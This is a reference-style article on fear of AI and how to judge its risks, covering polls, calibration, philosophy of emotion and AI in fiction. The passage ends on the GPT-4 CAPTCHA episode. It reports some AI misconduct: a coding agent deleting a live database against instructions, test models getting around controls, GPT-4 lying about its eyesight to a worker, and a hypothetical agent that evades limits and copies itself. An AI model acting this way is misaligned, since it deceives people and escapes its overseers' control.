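# Fear of artificial intelligence and the calibrated assessment of its risks

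## What people fear about AI, and what a calibrated judgement is

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is the emotion people feel when they believe that AI systems, or the future those systems may bring, are dangerous. AI is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as answering questions in ordinary language, making pictures and finding faults in computer code. AI agents can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI in daily life at almost a billion. People's fears about AI range from losing a job to the extinction of humanity.

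Fear of AI comes partly from evidence and partly from temperament, films and much older stories about machines, and a person usually cannot say in what proportions. The source of a fear does not settle whether it is correct. A worry that began with a film may still be right, and reading all the technical papers does not guarantee that someone has judged the risks correctly.

Psychologists use "fear" to mean an emotional response to something a person sees as dangerous, which prepares them to avoid it. Anxiety is a longer-lasting unease about a threat that is uncertain or not yet present. Much of what people call fear of AI is closer to anxiety, since most of the events they fear have not happened to them and some have not happened to anyone.

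### Four things that go by the name of fear

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may mean that they feel afraid, that they think harm is likely, that they think any harm would be serious, or that they want somebody to do something about it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

In telephone fraud with a cloned voice, a criminal uses software to imitate a relative in trouble. A woman may feel afraid whenever an unknown number calls, yet believe that no fraudster will pick her, that her bank would refund the money, and that the present rules are good enough. Her brother expects such a call within the year but isn't worried, because he would lose nothing and sees nothing worth changing. Their father thinks a successful call would be a disaster because it would empty his savings, but he thinks the chance is close to zero, doesn't worry about it, and wants no new rules.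 Their mother is calm and thinks the fraud is unlikely and the loss would be small, but she still wants banks to phone back before a large transfer because doing so costs almost nothing.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how he came to believe the risk was serious without feeling afraid. When he first heard, in 2013, that AI might destroy humanity, he laughed and asked whether this was like the film *I, Robot*. After reading more, he found the argument strong enough to take seriously, thought the stakes were very high, and went to work at a research institute that studied such risks. Yet he writes, "I wasn't viscerally worried." He could picture the flames and charred cities of a nuclear war, but AI brought to mind "nano-bots", which he was not good at imagining. Many of the colleagues he met felt the same way.

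The fear can also come after the belief. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, describes how one reader's gut feeling caught up with beliefs about AI risk that the reader already held, and warns of the personal costs. These two first-person accounts show that a gap between feeling and belief exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

Polls only partly separate feelings about AI, the probability of harm, its severity and the wish for action. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel (50% were more concerned than excited), how they rate its risks for society (57% said high or very high) and whether they want more control over its use in their own lives (61% did). Only the first question is about a feeling.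 The 57% made a judgement, but an ambiguous one, since "high risk" can mean that harm is likely, that it would be severe, or both. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and answered separately on how predictable its consequences are and whether it requires regulation. This separates the wish for action from the judgement of risk, but that judgement still combines probability and severity.

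Support for legal requirements on AI is high even among people who think current regulation is too strict. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a statistical model of survey answers to estimate this support at 72.9%, compared with 93.4% among people who think current regulation is not strict enough.

### The harms people have in mind

When people explain in their own words why they fear AI, they cite the loss of human abilities and connections more often than extinction. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 27% of those who rate the risks high gave this loss as their main reason. Another 18% cited false or unreliable information, 17% human control over AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. Some of the concerns about control were fairly undramatic, such as one man's worry that society would be too slow to regulate AI. *Perceptions of AI Across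 Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, lists job loss, privacy and surveillance, and loss of control as the main concerns.

Together, these sources describe six kinds of feared harm: lost work, deception and political manipulation, surveillance, misuse as a weapon, loss of human control, and loss of human worth or connection. In judging these fears, it matters a great deal whether a harm has already happened often enough to be counted.

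Criminals and others already use AI to deceive people. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a synthetic video spread the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Both cases come from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of AI risks by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Bengio and colleagues also find scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, but say there is no systematic data on how common or damaging they are. Political manipulation is less well documented. In experiments, AI-written material can change people's beliefs as well as human writing does, but Bengio and colleagues found that real-world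 use, though it exists, was not yet widespread.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its records rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. As the World Internet Conference points out, the monitor collects media reports and sorts them automatically, so changes in coverage or in the method of collection can change the total even if the harms stay level.

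Surveillance is also already happening, since police forces and companies run systems that recognise faces and track people. One study covered in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that security and surveillance risks lowered Americans' trust in AI, especially in health care. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, so its omission of privacy doesn't indicate how large the privacy risk is.

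Loss of work and loss of human worth happen gradually, and it is hard to establish what causes either. Research by the Bank of Korea, cited by the World Internet Conference, found 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. This pattern suggests that AI played a part, but the Bank could not separate its effect from other changes in hiring. The evidence on skills includes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised mathematics, some of them with an AI tutor that could simply give the answers. Those pupils did better in practice, but in an examination without the tutor they scored about 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI help. The evidence on human connection is weaker. Bengio and colleagues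 report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their cyber operations, but there is no recorded attack with a biological weapon that AI helped a novice build. The evidence for that risk is indirect. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help.

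Loss of control is the fear with the fewest incidents to count. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and on evidence up to December 2025 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Smaller failures have happened. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached and affected real outside systems. OpenAI's models had got around controls, while Anthropic's had reached them because the test environment was misconfigured. People regained control each time, so none of these incidents fits the definition. They are still evidence about how likely a full loss of control is, though reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give them.

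Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such an event could happen only once, so no one will ever have even poor data on how often it occurs.

### Probability, severity and expected loss

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and probability is how likely it is to happen. A probability means little without a time period, because "10% by 2030" and "10% eventually" are very different claims. Multiplying severity by probability gives the expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing £500 to a fraudster has an expected loss of £50, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing £1 million has an expected loss of £100. The rarer harm therefore deserves twice the weight, and ranking the two by probability alone would put them in the wrong order.

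Risk is easy to calculate when the potential loss is money. It is much harder when the loss is a friendship, a skill or the human species, because people disagree about the severity and may refuse to put a number on it. The probability may be just as uncertain. When the World Internet Conference ranks risks for a response, it replaces probability with "urgency", which combines harm already occurring, speed of spread and the time left to intervene, with no numerical thresholds. This can work for fraud, but when people dispute how likely a catastrophe is, they will mostly end up disputing how urgent it is instead.

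### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of many events, about one in ten should happen. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

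Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and one of them happens. The penalty for that event is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The penalty for each of the other nine is (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. The ten penalties add up to 0.90, an average of 0.09. A more frightened forecaster gives each event a 40% chance, and a dismissive one gives each 0%.

| Forecast on every question | Penalty on the event that happened | Penalty on each of the nine that did not | Brier score |
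|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who said 40% scored twice as badly as the one who said 10%. The 10% forecaster was well calibrated, but her forecasts did not distinguish the event that happened from the nine that didn't. Someone who had said 100% for that event and 0% for the rest would have received a perfect score of zero.

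The forecaster who said 0% every time scored 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 of the forecaster who said 10% (lower is better). The Brier score counts every question equally, so if the one event that came true was a catastrophe, the person who said 0% and prepared for nothing made a far worse mistake than the score shows. Severity has to be assessed separately. A single question is also too little to judge a forecaster by. If the event that happened had been the only question, the 40% forecaster would have scored 0.36 and the 10% forecaster 0.81, which is one reason rare harms are so hard to score.

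### Why a feeling has no Brier score

We can test a 10% forecast against events, but we can't test a feeling of fear this way because it includes no estimate of how often something will happen, and so no number to compare with the outcome.

Judgement is difficult partly because feelings have mixed causes. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two sources of affect, the felt goodness or badness of a thing or of one's present state. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging, and incidental affect comes from something unrelated, such as a bad mood. In the paper's example, a charity worker shows a photograph of a starving child to a woman enjoying an ice cream in a sunny park. Her reaction to the child is integral and her good mood is incidental, but both may influence her donation. People ask themselves how they feel about a thing without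 necessarily knowing what caused the feeling. A man who reads about chatbots after a sleepless night, for example, may attribute his gloom to the chatbots.

Even without its incidental part, the feeling would not measure the risk. According to *The complementary role of affect-based and cognitive heuristics*, integral affect tends to be insensitive to scale, magnitude and probability. A reader may feel about equally bad about a 1% and a 20% chance of disaster, so nobody can infer the probability from the strength of the feeling.

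The word "calibrated" therefore applies to a fear of AI only indirectly. It means that the fear is in proportion to how likely and how severe the person thinks the harm is, and that the person has judged both well. This is roughly what philosophers mean by a fitting fear. Someone can have excellent estimates but feel far more or far less fear than they warrant, or have a fear that matches their estimates perfectly when the estimates are bad.

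People can err by fearing AI too much or too little. Excessive fear is the more familiar error, and it can distract people from likelier harms or lead them to refuse a useful tool. Governments face their own version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

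Too little fear is harder to notice than too much, because nothing feels wrong. Carlsmith once took his own calm as a sign that the arguments might be weak, but he came to trust that calm less. A harm can seem abstract until it happens, as the Second World War did in 1935. His *Predictable updating about AI risk* offers a check that people can use before the outcome is known. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. She should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance, but thinks she is as likely as not to say 5% after trying the next model, is already too low. The check also applies to excessive alarm. Someone who says 40% today and is certain she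 will say 10% next year should say 10% now.

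## When fear is a reasonable response to danger

A good estimate of a harm does not settle whether it makes sense to fear it. Philosophers of emotion distinguish between whether something is dangerous and whether a person is better off fearing it, since someone can be right about the danger and still be worse off for being afraid.

### Fitting fear and useful fear

A fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion*, use a growling dog to show which reasons bear on whether fear is fitting. Fear of a pug is unfitting because a pug is too small to do much harm. That dogs can "smell fear", or that a good parent would set a braver example, may be good reasons to stay calm, but they don't make the dog any less dangerous. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review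 of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a later book by the same pair, explains that to be fearsome is to merit fear, which is different from causing it. To illustrate proportion, Christine Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, adapts an older example in which intense fear suits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

A fitting fear can be unhelpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in a burning house who panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs through the nearest door, forgetting that it leads to the one part of the house without an exit. His fear was justified, but it contributed to his death. An unfitting emotion can also be useful, as in the encyclopedia's example of a customer who has lost his receipt and rages at a blameless shop clerk until the clerk gives in. Fear of AI can likewise be fitting but unhelpful, or unfitting but useful. A translator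 may be right that software is taking her work, yet be so frightened that she keeps putting off retraining. A man who wildly overestimates the risk of voice-cloning fraud may hang up on every caller and ring back, and the habit may one day save his money.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes fittingness from warrant, which depends on the evidence a person has. A swimmer who sees a realistic model shark beside her has good reason to be afraid, even though marine biologists are steering it by remote control and she is in no danger. Her fear is warranted but unfitting. The same is true of someone who mistakes a convincing fake video for news of an attack, and it would be unfair to call him irrational.

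Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, doubts that fear is always worth having, even when it is fitting. People can want to avoid a threat without fearing it, and Paytas argues that a fearless person acts on her values more reliably and has less inner conflict. Carlsmith decided to work on AI risk without feeling worried, which shows that belief can be enough to motivate someone, though he was calm partly because he was bad at imagining the danger.

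### Whether fear is evidence of danger

Tappolet argues that emotions are perceptions of value. On her view, fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents a flower as having a certain colour. Both can be accurate or inaccurate, and we can't control either at will. Both can persist despite what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a visitor facing a huge, angry tiger may still feel afraid even though she knows the bars are solid. Tappolet concludes only that being afraid of a dog gives a person some justification for believing it is dangerous, though other evidence can defeat that justification.

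The philosopher Michael Brady argues that fear prompts a search for reasons to believe something is dangerous but does not supply those reasons. *Emotional Insight* (2016), a summary of his book of the same name, compares seeing a car in the outside lane with fearing a bull in a farmer's field. In normal conditions, a driver who sees the car needs no further reason to believe it is there. A walker who feels afraid of the bull still wants to know whether it is dangerous, and his fear keeps his attention on the bull while he finds out. Monteleone, in a review of *Emotional Insight*, illustrates the point with a lion. Once someone has noticed the claws and teeth, his fear adds nothing to the case that the lion is dangerous. Until then, his fear can stand in for reasons he has not yet found.

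Brady accepts that people who feel a need for reasons tend to look for ones that confirm the emotion they started with, and he thinks only good habits of attention prevent this. Monteleone objects more strongly, using the example of a dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him. The anger helps the driver shift the blame instead of starting an honest inquiry into who was at fault. On this view, the wish to find out the truth comes from the person, and the emotion may help or hinder it. A woman frightened by a headline about AI may spend the whole evening reading, but whether she ends up better informed depends on whether she also looks for reasons to be less afraid.

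Tappolet replies that people who disagree about a danger naturally point to its features, just as someone who wants to convince a friend that it is raining points out of the window. Pointing to the rain does not rule out that seeing it was evidence. Critics have also argued that if fear could justify a belief in danger, emotions would justify themselves. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* answers by developing the comparison with perception further.

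Tappolet seems right about bulls and dogs, which people can see. The disagreement matters less for AI, because fear of an AI catastrophe rests on what a person has read, heard or imagined, not on seeing the danger. Tappolet accepts that a fear is only as well justified as the beliefs and experiences it rests on. For example, if a trustworthy friend has told you that a fierce-looking dog is a toothless puppy, your fear of its teeth is unjustified. On either account, a person who fears AI has to examine the article, film or conversation behind the fear.

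### Fears that persist against one's own judgement

D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant when a person has it despite making a conflicting judgement. People who fear flying typically know that the drive to the airport is more dangerous. They don't worry when their friends fly, and they don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves. If someone points this out, they say they can't help being afraid. Their fear alone doesn't show that they believe they are in danger. Similarly, a man who feels dread whenever he opens a chatbot, but has changed nothing about his savings, his plans or his advice to his children, may not believe that disaster is near, though he may just think that nothing would help.

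D'Arms and Jacobson explain such fears by proposing that people evaluate danger in two separate ways, through an evolved mechanism that needs no concepts and through judgement in words. The most common phobias concern things that threatened early humans, such as insects, snakes and heights. If this explanation is right, fear of AI should give way to argument more easily than fear of snakes, because early humans never encountered computers. This prediction is uncertain, because AI may have features that early humans did encounter, such as a stranger's voice.

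When feeling and judgement conflict, the feeling is sometimes right. In Tappolet's example, someone feels afraid on a street at night while judging that there is nothing to fear. Such a conflict is a reason to re-examine both the fear and the judgement.

A fear that persists after a person judges that there is no danger seems irrational, yet nobody calls it irrational to keep seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after learning that they are equal. Brady argues that the difference is that the frightened person keeps attending to a danger she does not believe in. Tappolet objects that this cannot explain why boredom and disgust raise the same problem, since they often turn attention away. She argues instead that people can retrain their emotional habits but not their eyesight. Much of this training is social. Young rhesus monkeys, for example, develop a fear of snakes only when they see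 other monkeys afraid of them. A person who concludes that her dread of AI is groundless can therefore work on changing it, even if she cannot stop feeling it immediately.

### The smoke-detector argument

Smoke detectors often go off when someone burns the toast, and people put up with this because a detector that missed a real fire could get them killed. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that the body's defences, including anxiety, evolved to work in the same way. A false alarm does little harm and a missed danger may be fatal, so a well-adjusted system will produce many alarms that turn out to be unnecessary.

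Suppose a danger is present with probability p and would cause a loss of L. A precaution would completely prevent that loss, but it uses up C whether or not the danger is present. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. In Nesse's example, running from a noise that may be a lion uses 100 calories and an attack would mean a loss of 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

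With C = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. The table gives the expected results over 10,000 occasions with the same chance of danger.

| Chance of danger each time | Real dangers | False alarms if the precaution is always taken | Cost of always taking it | Loss from never taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
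| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If each alarm has a 0.2% chance of being real, 998 in every 1,000 are false, yet ignoring them all would do twice as much harm as heeding them. Nesse writes that 99% of responses in the lion case will be false alarms, but this holds only for noises at the threshold for running. Louder and closer noises also make people run, and a larger share of those come from lions.

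Strong precautions can therefore be reasonable even when the probability of harm is low. In 2025, for example, AI developers added safeguards to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. If an attack would be enormously harmful and the safeguards were a small burden by comparison, adding them was sensible even if an attack was very unlikely. So neither the safeguards nor the strength of people's fear shows that an attack is likely.

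An alarm can be set correctly and still produce a long run of false alarms. If each alarm has a 0.2% chance of being real, there is about an 82% chance that a hundred in a row will be false. They would also all be false if there were no danger, so an observer learns very little from the run.

The conclusion depends on the precaution being effective and requiring little sacrifice. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.2%, and if taking it means losing 100 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10%. A long pause in AI development might delay useful medicines, so people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may disagree about a pause because they weigh such delays differently. Nesse points out that when better information makes danger easier to tell from noise, a system can give fewer false alarms without becoming less safe.

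His argument also explains why a useful fear is so often unfitting. Someone who runs from a rustle may be afraid of something that isn't dangerous, but the tendency to fear such sounds may still be worth having.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The rule that a precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C can seem to require too much. A stranger might say that a hidden AI will destroy £1,000 trillion of property unless you give him £1. If you assign this a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss is £1,000, so under the rule you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a bigger loss. *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the problem a well-known form. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an immense reward.

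One reply is that the probability assigned to a threat should fall as the claimed loss grows, since anyone can exaggerate a threat. If the probability falls at least as fast as the loss grows, claiming a larger loss never raises the expected loss. This reply works well against a stranger who invents numbers, but it is less convincing when the size of the harm follows from a mechanism that people can examine, as with a pandemic.

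Another reply is that paying the stranger also has a tiny chance of causing the disaster, just as stopping an AI project has a tiny chance of preventing the invention that would have saved everyone. With no evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out. But they have to cancel almost exactly, because when the loss is large enough, even a minute difference between the probabilities determines which choice is better.

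Small risks add up, which is a problem for the view, held by some people, that any probability below a cutoff can be ignored. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of one in ten thousand. Someone who takes a one-in-twenty-thousand chance of death every day for thirty years has about a 42% chance of dying from it, although each day's risk is below Buffon's cutoff.

One can also cap the severity, so that no loss counts for more than some maximum and C/L never falls below a fixed level. The drawback is that, beyond the cap, a disaster that kills many more people counts as hardly any worse. This resembles scope insensitivity, the habit of responding about equally to harms that differ greatly in size.

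None of these replies is fully satisfactory, but the objection does not apply to every argument for caution about AI. It defeats the claim that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction should override everything else. It has little force against someone who argues from evidence that the chance is 1%, because people commonly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The disagreement is then an ordinary one about whether 1% is a good estimate.

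### Sunstein and Kahan on public fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats public fear largely as error. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, pick up alarm from one another, and react to how bad an outcome would be while hardly responding to how likely it is. He calls this last habit probability neglect. He also criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He argues that the strongest versions forbid everything, because acting and not acting both carry risks. He wants governments to rely more on expert comparison of costs and benefits, though he allows special care against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

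Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, replied with several colleagues in 2006 and developed his own account in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008). He holds that emotion also expresses people's values and cultural commitments. One American may fear guns and another may fear being unable to defend himself, and each fear reflects a view of a good society. If so, officials who dismiss a fear as a miscalculation may be overruling the public's values while claiming only to correct its mistakes. Sunstein answered that a democracy should respect people's values but need not act on their factual mistakes.

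D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish risk, which researchers can study with statistics, from fearsomeness, which is a matter of evaluation. For example, researchers may count how many users of AI companion apps come to depend on them, but people may still disagree about how bad that dependence is and whether to fear it, which statistics can't settle.

Kahan's case is strongest on how bad a harm would be, and Sunstein's on how likely it is. Kahan's own research blurs this division, because it suggests that cultural commitments also shape people's factual beliefs. Whether a gun in the house makes a family safer is a factual question, however much it matters to the people arguing about it. Values may explain why a person expects AI to cause mass unemployment, but they don't make mass unemployment more likely. Experts have cultural commitments too, so their estimates need checking as much as anyone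 else's.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by its origin, for example by dismissing a fear because it has a psychological cause. A woman whose fear of AI began with a film may now have much better reasons for it.

In *Emotions, Rationality, and Mind/Body*, Patricia Greenspan discusses a man who feels jealous when his wife exchanges glances with someone at a party. Biology and upbringing may explain his reaction, but to find out whether it is appropriate, he has to learn what the glance meant. His wife and a colleague were in fact reacting to a third person's professional blunder. Explaining a feeling is different from assessing whether it is appropriate. D'Arms and Jacobson make the converse point about phobias, noting that evolution explains why people fear garter snakes even though the snakes aren't dangerous.

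The cause of a fear has some bearing on how far to trust it. If a person would have been just as afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, her fear is not evidence that it is. Learning this removes one reason to think AI is dangerous, but it does not show that AI is safe. Similarly, an engineer whose salary depends on an AI company has a motive to feel calm about AI, but he may still be right.

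### Five tests for a fear

The following five tests of whether a fear is reasonable are this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has validated them as a measure. They ask whether the fear changes with the evidence, with the probability of the harm, and with the size of the harm, whether it is independent of unrelated mood, and whether it concerns a specific way the harm could happen. The last test matters because a person whose fear prompts a search for reasons needs to know what to look for.

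Suppose Ruth and Martin both rate their fear of AI at eight out of ten. Ruth is afraid that people will lose control of AI agents. She became more worried when OpenAI disclosed that its models had got around controls, but Anthropic's disclosure worried her less because its models had not had to defeat any controls. She puts the chance of a disaster in her lifetime at 5% and would be much calmer if she thought it was 0.5%. An agent that wiped one company's records would frighten her less than one that shut down every hospital in a country. A bad night's sleep makes little difference to her fear. She can also describe how a disaster might happen. A company could give an agent wide access to its systems, and the agent could get around the limits on it and copy itself to other computers faster than staff could shut it down.

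Martin is afraid of voice-cloning fraud. When his bank started phoning customers back before large transfers, he felt no safer. He is just as afraid whether he hears that one customer in ten or one in ten thousand will be a victim, and whether he stands to lose £50 or his savings. On sunny weekends the fear almost disappears. When his daughter asks how a fraudster would get at his money, he says they can do anything now.

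Ruth's fear passes all five tests and Martin's fails them all, even though criminals already commit the fraud he fears and nobody has yet seen the loss of control she fears. The tests measure how reliable a fear is as a guide, not how common the harm is. Martin may be in real danger, but his bank's figures would be a better guide to it than his feelings. Ruth's fear follows her estimates closely, so if 5% is far too high, her fear is too strong as well. The tests also apply to people who feel no fear. If Ruth's husband is calm about AI and can't think of any evidence that would worry him, his calm fails the first test.

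## Stories about thinking machines and the history of technology alarms

Carlsmith thought of *I, Robot* when he first heard that AI might destroy humanity. People told such stories about artificial beings long before anyone could build one. They have also raised alarms about many earlier technologies, and some commentators cite those alarms as proof that the fear of AI is mistaken.

### The made being that turns on its maker

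The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, from about 800 BCE. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BCE, who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Talos was a danger to his makers' enemies, but the being that harms its own maker later became the more familiar figure.

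In the Jewish legend of the golem, a man brings a clay figure to life. Jacob Grimm published a version in 1808 in which the maker writes *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on the figure's forehead. The golem does the housework but grows every day, until its maker can no longer reach the word. He orders it to pull off his boots, and when it bends down he rubs out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". The clay collapses and crushes him. The golem never disobeys its maker, who dies because he waited too long to stop it.

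In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature, and everyone the creature approaches drives him away. Aggrieved, he kills Frankenstein's brother, friend and bride. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, a factory sells artificial workers all over the world, who revolt and kill every human but one. Čapek wrote the play soon after the Russian Revolution, and the uprising is as much a workers' revolt as a machine fault. In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Tlili (2025) applies to AI a literary theory that monsters reflect the fears and wishes of the society that invents them. The theory fits *R.U.R.* well, but the paper is an interpretation without data and doesn't establish what any particular person fears.

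Isaac Asimov found the plot tiresome. He called the dread of man-made beings the "Frankenstein complex" and argued that people who put handles on knives and insulation on wires would presumably build safeguards into robots too. His robots obey built-in laws that forbid them to harm people, but such reassuring stories are no better as evidence than frightening ones. Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in fiction, finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to these laws. "The Laws are a storytelling device," she says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and many of Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong.

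Newspapers applied the old plot to the first computers. According to a 2018 article on Oxford University Press's blog, they warned that thinking machines would make essential workers redundant and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer went on show, reporters found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". No computer of the time could hold a conversation or run a factory, so people had this fear well before any machine could have justified it. That is a reason to doubt that today's fear is purely a response to today's machines, but it doesn't show that the fear is still premature.

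### Hopes that come with fears

Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
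| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Each hope turns into the matching fear when people lose control of the machine. Dihal explains in a lecture that the two are hard to separate because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil the hopes, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. A robot nurse able to judge what a patient needs, for example, could also judge that the patient's instructions are wrong.

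The table includes several harms that people fear today, such as lost work, lost connection and loss of control. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud, but fraud doesn't fit well anywhere in the table, perhaps because it makes a dull story. People who get their idea of AI from fiction may find it easy to imagine a revolt but not think of a phone call from a scammer posing as a relative.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented eight narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic, to a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. When asked what AI is, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. The narratives about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the optimistic narratives, AI making life easier and AI extending life, and none of the pessimistic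 ones produced more excitement than concern.

The survey can't show that stories caused the worry, because most people have encountered such stories. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of attitudes in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films on a list. That leaves few people for comparison, and they probably differ from the rest in other ways. The study also cites an analysis of *New York Times* coverage which found that articles about AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, so gloomy news is not an obvious cause either. To separate a story's effect from the traits of its audience, researchers have to assign stories to people at random.

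Literary evidence is useful for showing where an image came from and what people expect a dangerous AI to look like. The number of works in which machines revolt reflects what writers choose to write about, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a revolt.

### Whether Japan and the West differ because of their stories

According to a popular account, Westerners fear robots because they grew up with Frankenstein and the Terminator, while the Japanese like them because they grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot child created by Osamu Tezuka in 1952. In some versions, Shinto also makes a thinking machine seem less unnatural, because its followers find spirits in natural things.

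Stories about thinking machines do not divide neatly by country. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, Japanese comics and films have plenty of menacing machines, and American audiences love R2-D2 and WALL-E.

Measured attitudes don't fit the account well either. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were not especially positive. The sample was far from representative, since some participants came from online groups for owners of Sony's robot dog. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using timed word-sorting tasks as well as direct questions. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups more readily associated pleasant things with humans and weapons with robots.

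In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, however, Japanese adults were much less likely than Americans to be more concerned than excited about AI, and the studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also show that attitudes vary from place to place. But a gap between countries doesn't show what caused it. Japan also has an ageing population and a shortage of workers, so people there may be more likely to see a machine that does somebody's job as help. The older studies also asked only about robots, which are different from chatbots. Stories may contribute to the difference, but nobody has isolated their effect, and the simple contrast between a robot-loving Japan and a fearful West is probably wrong.

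### How one story changed in retelling

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources on their own. In one episode that became famous, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to tell people from programs.

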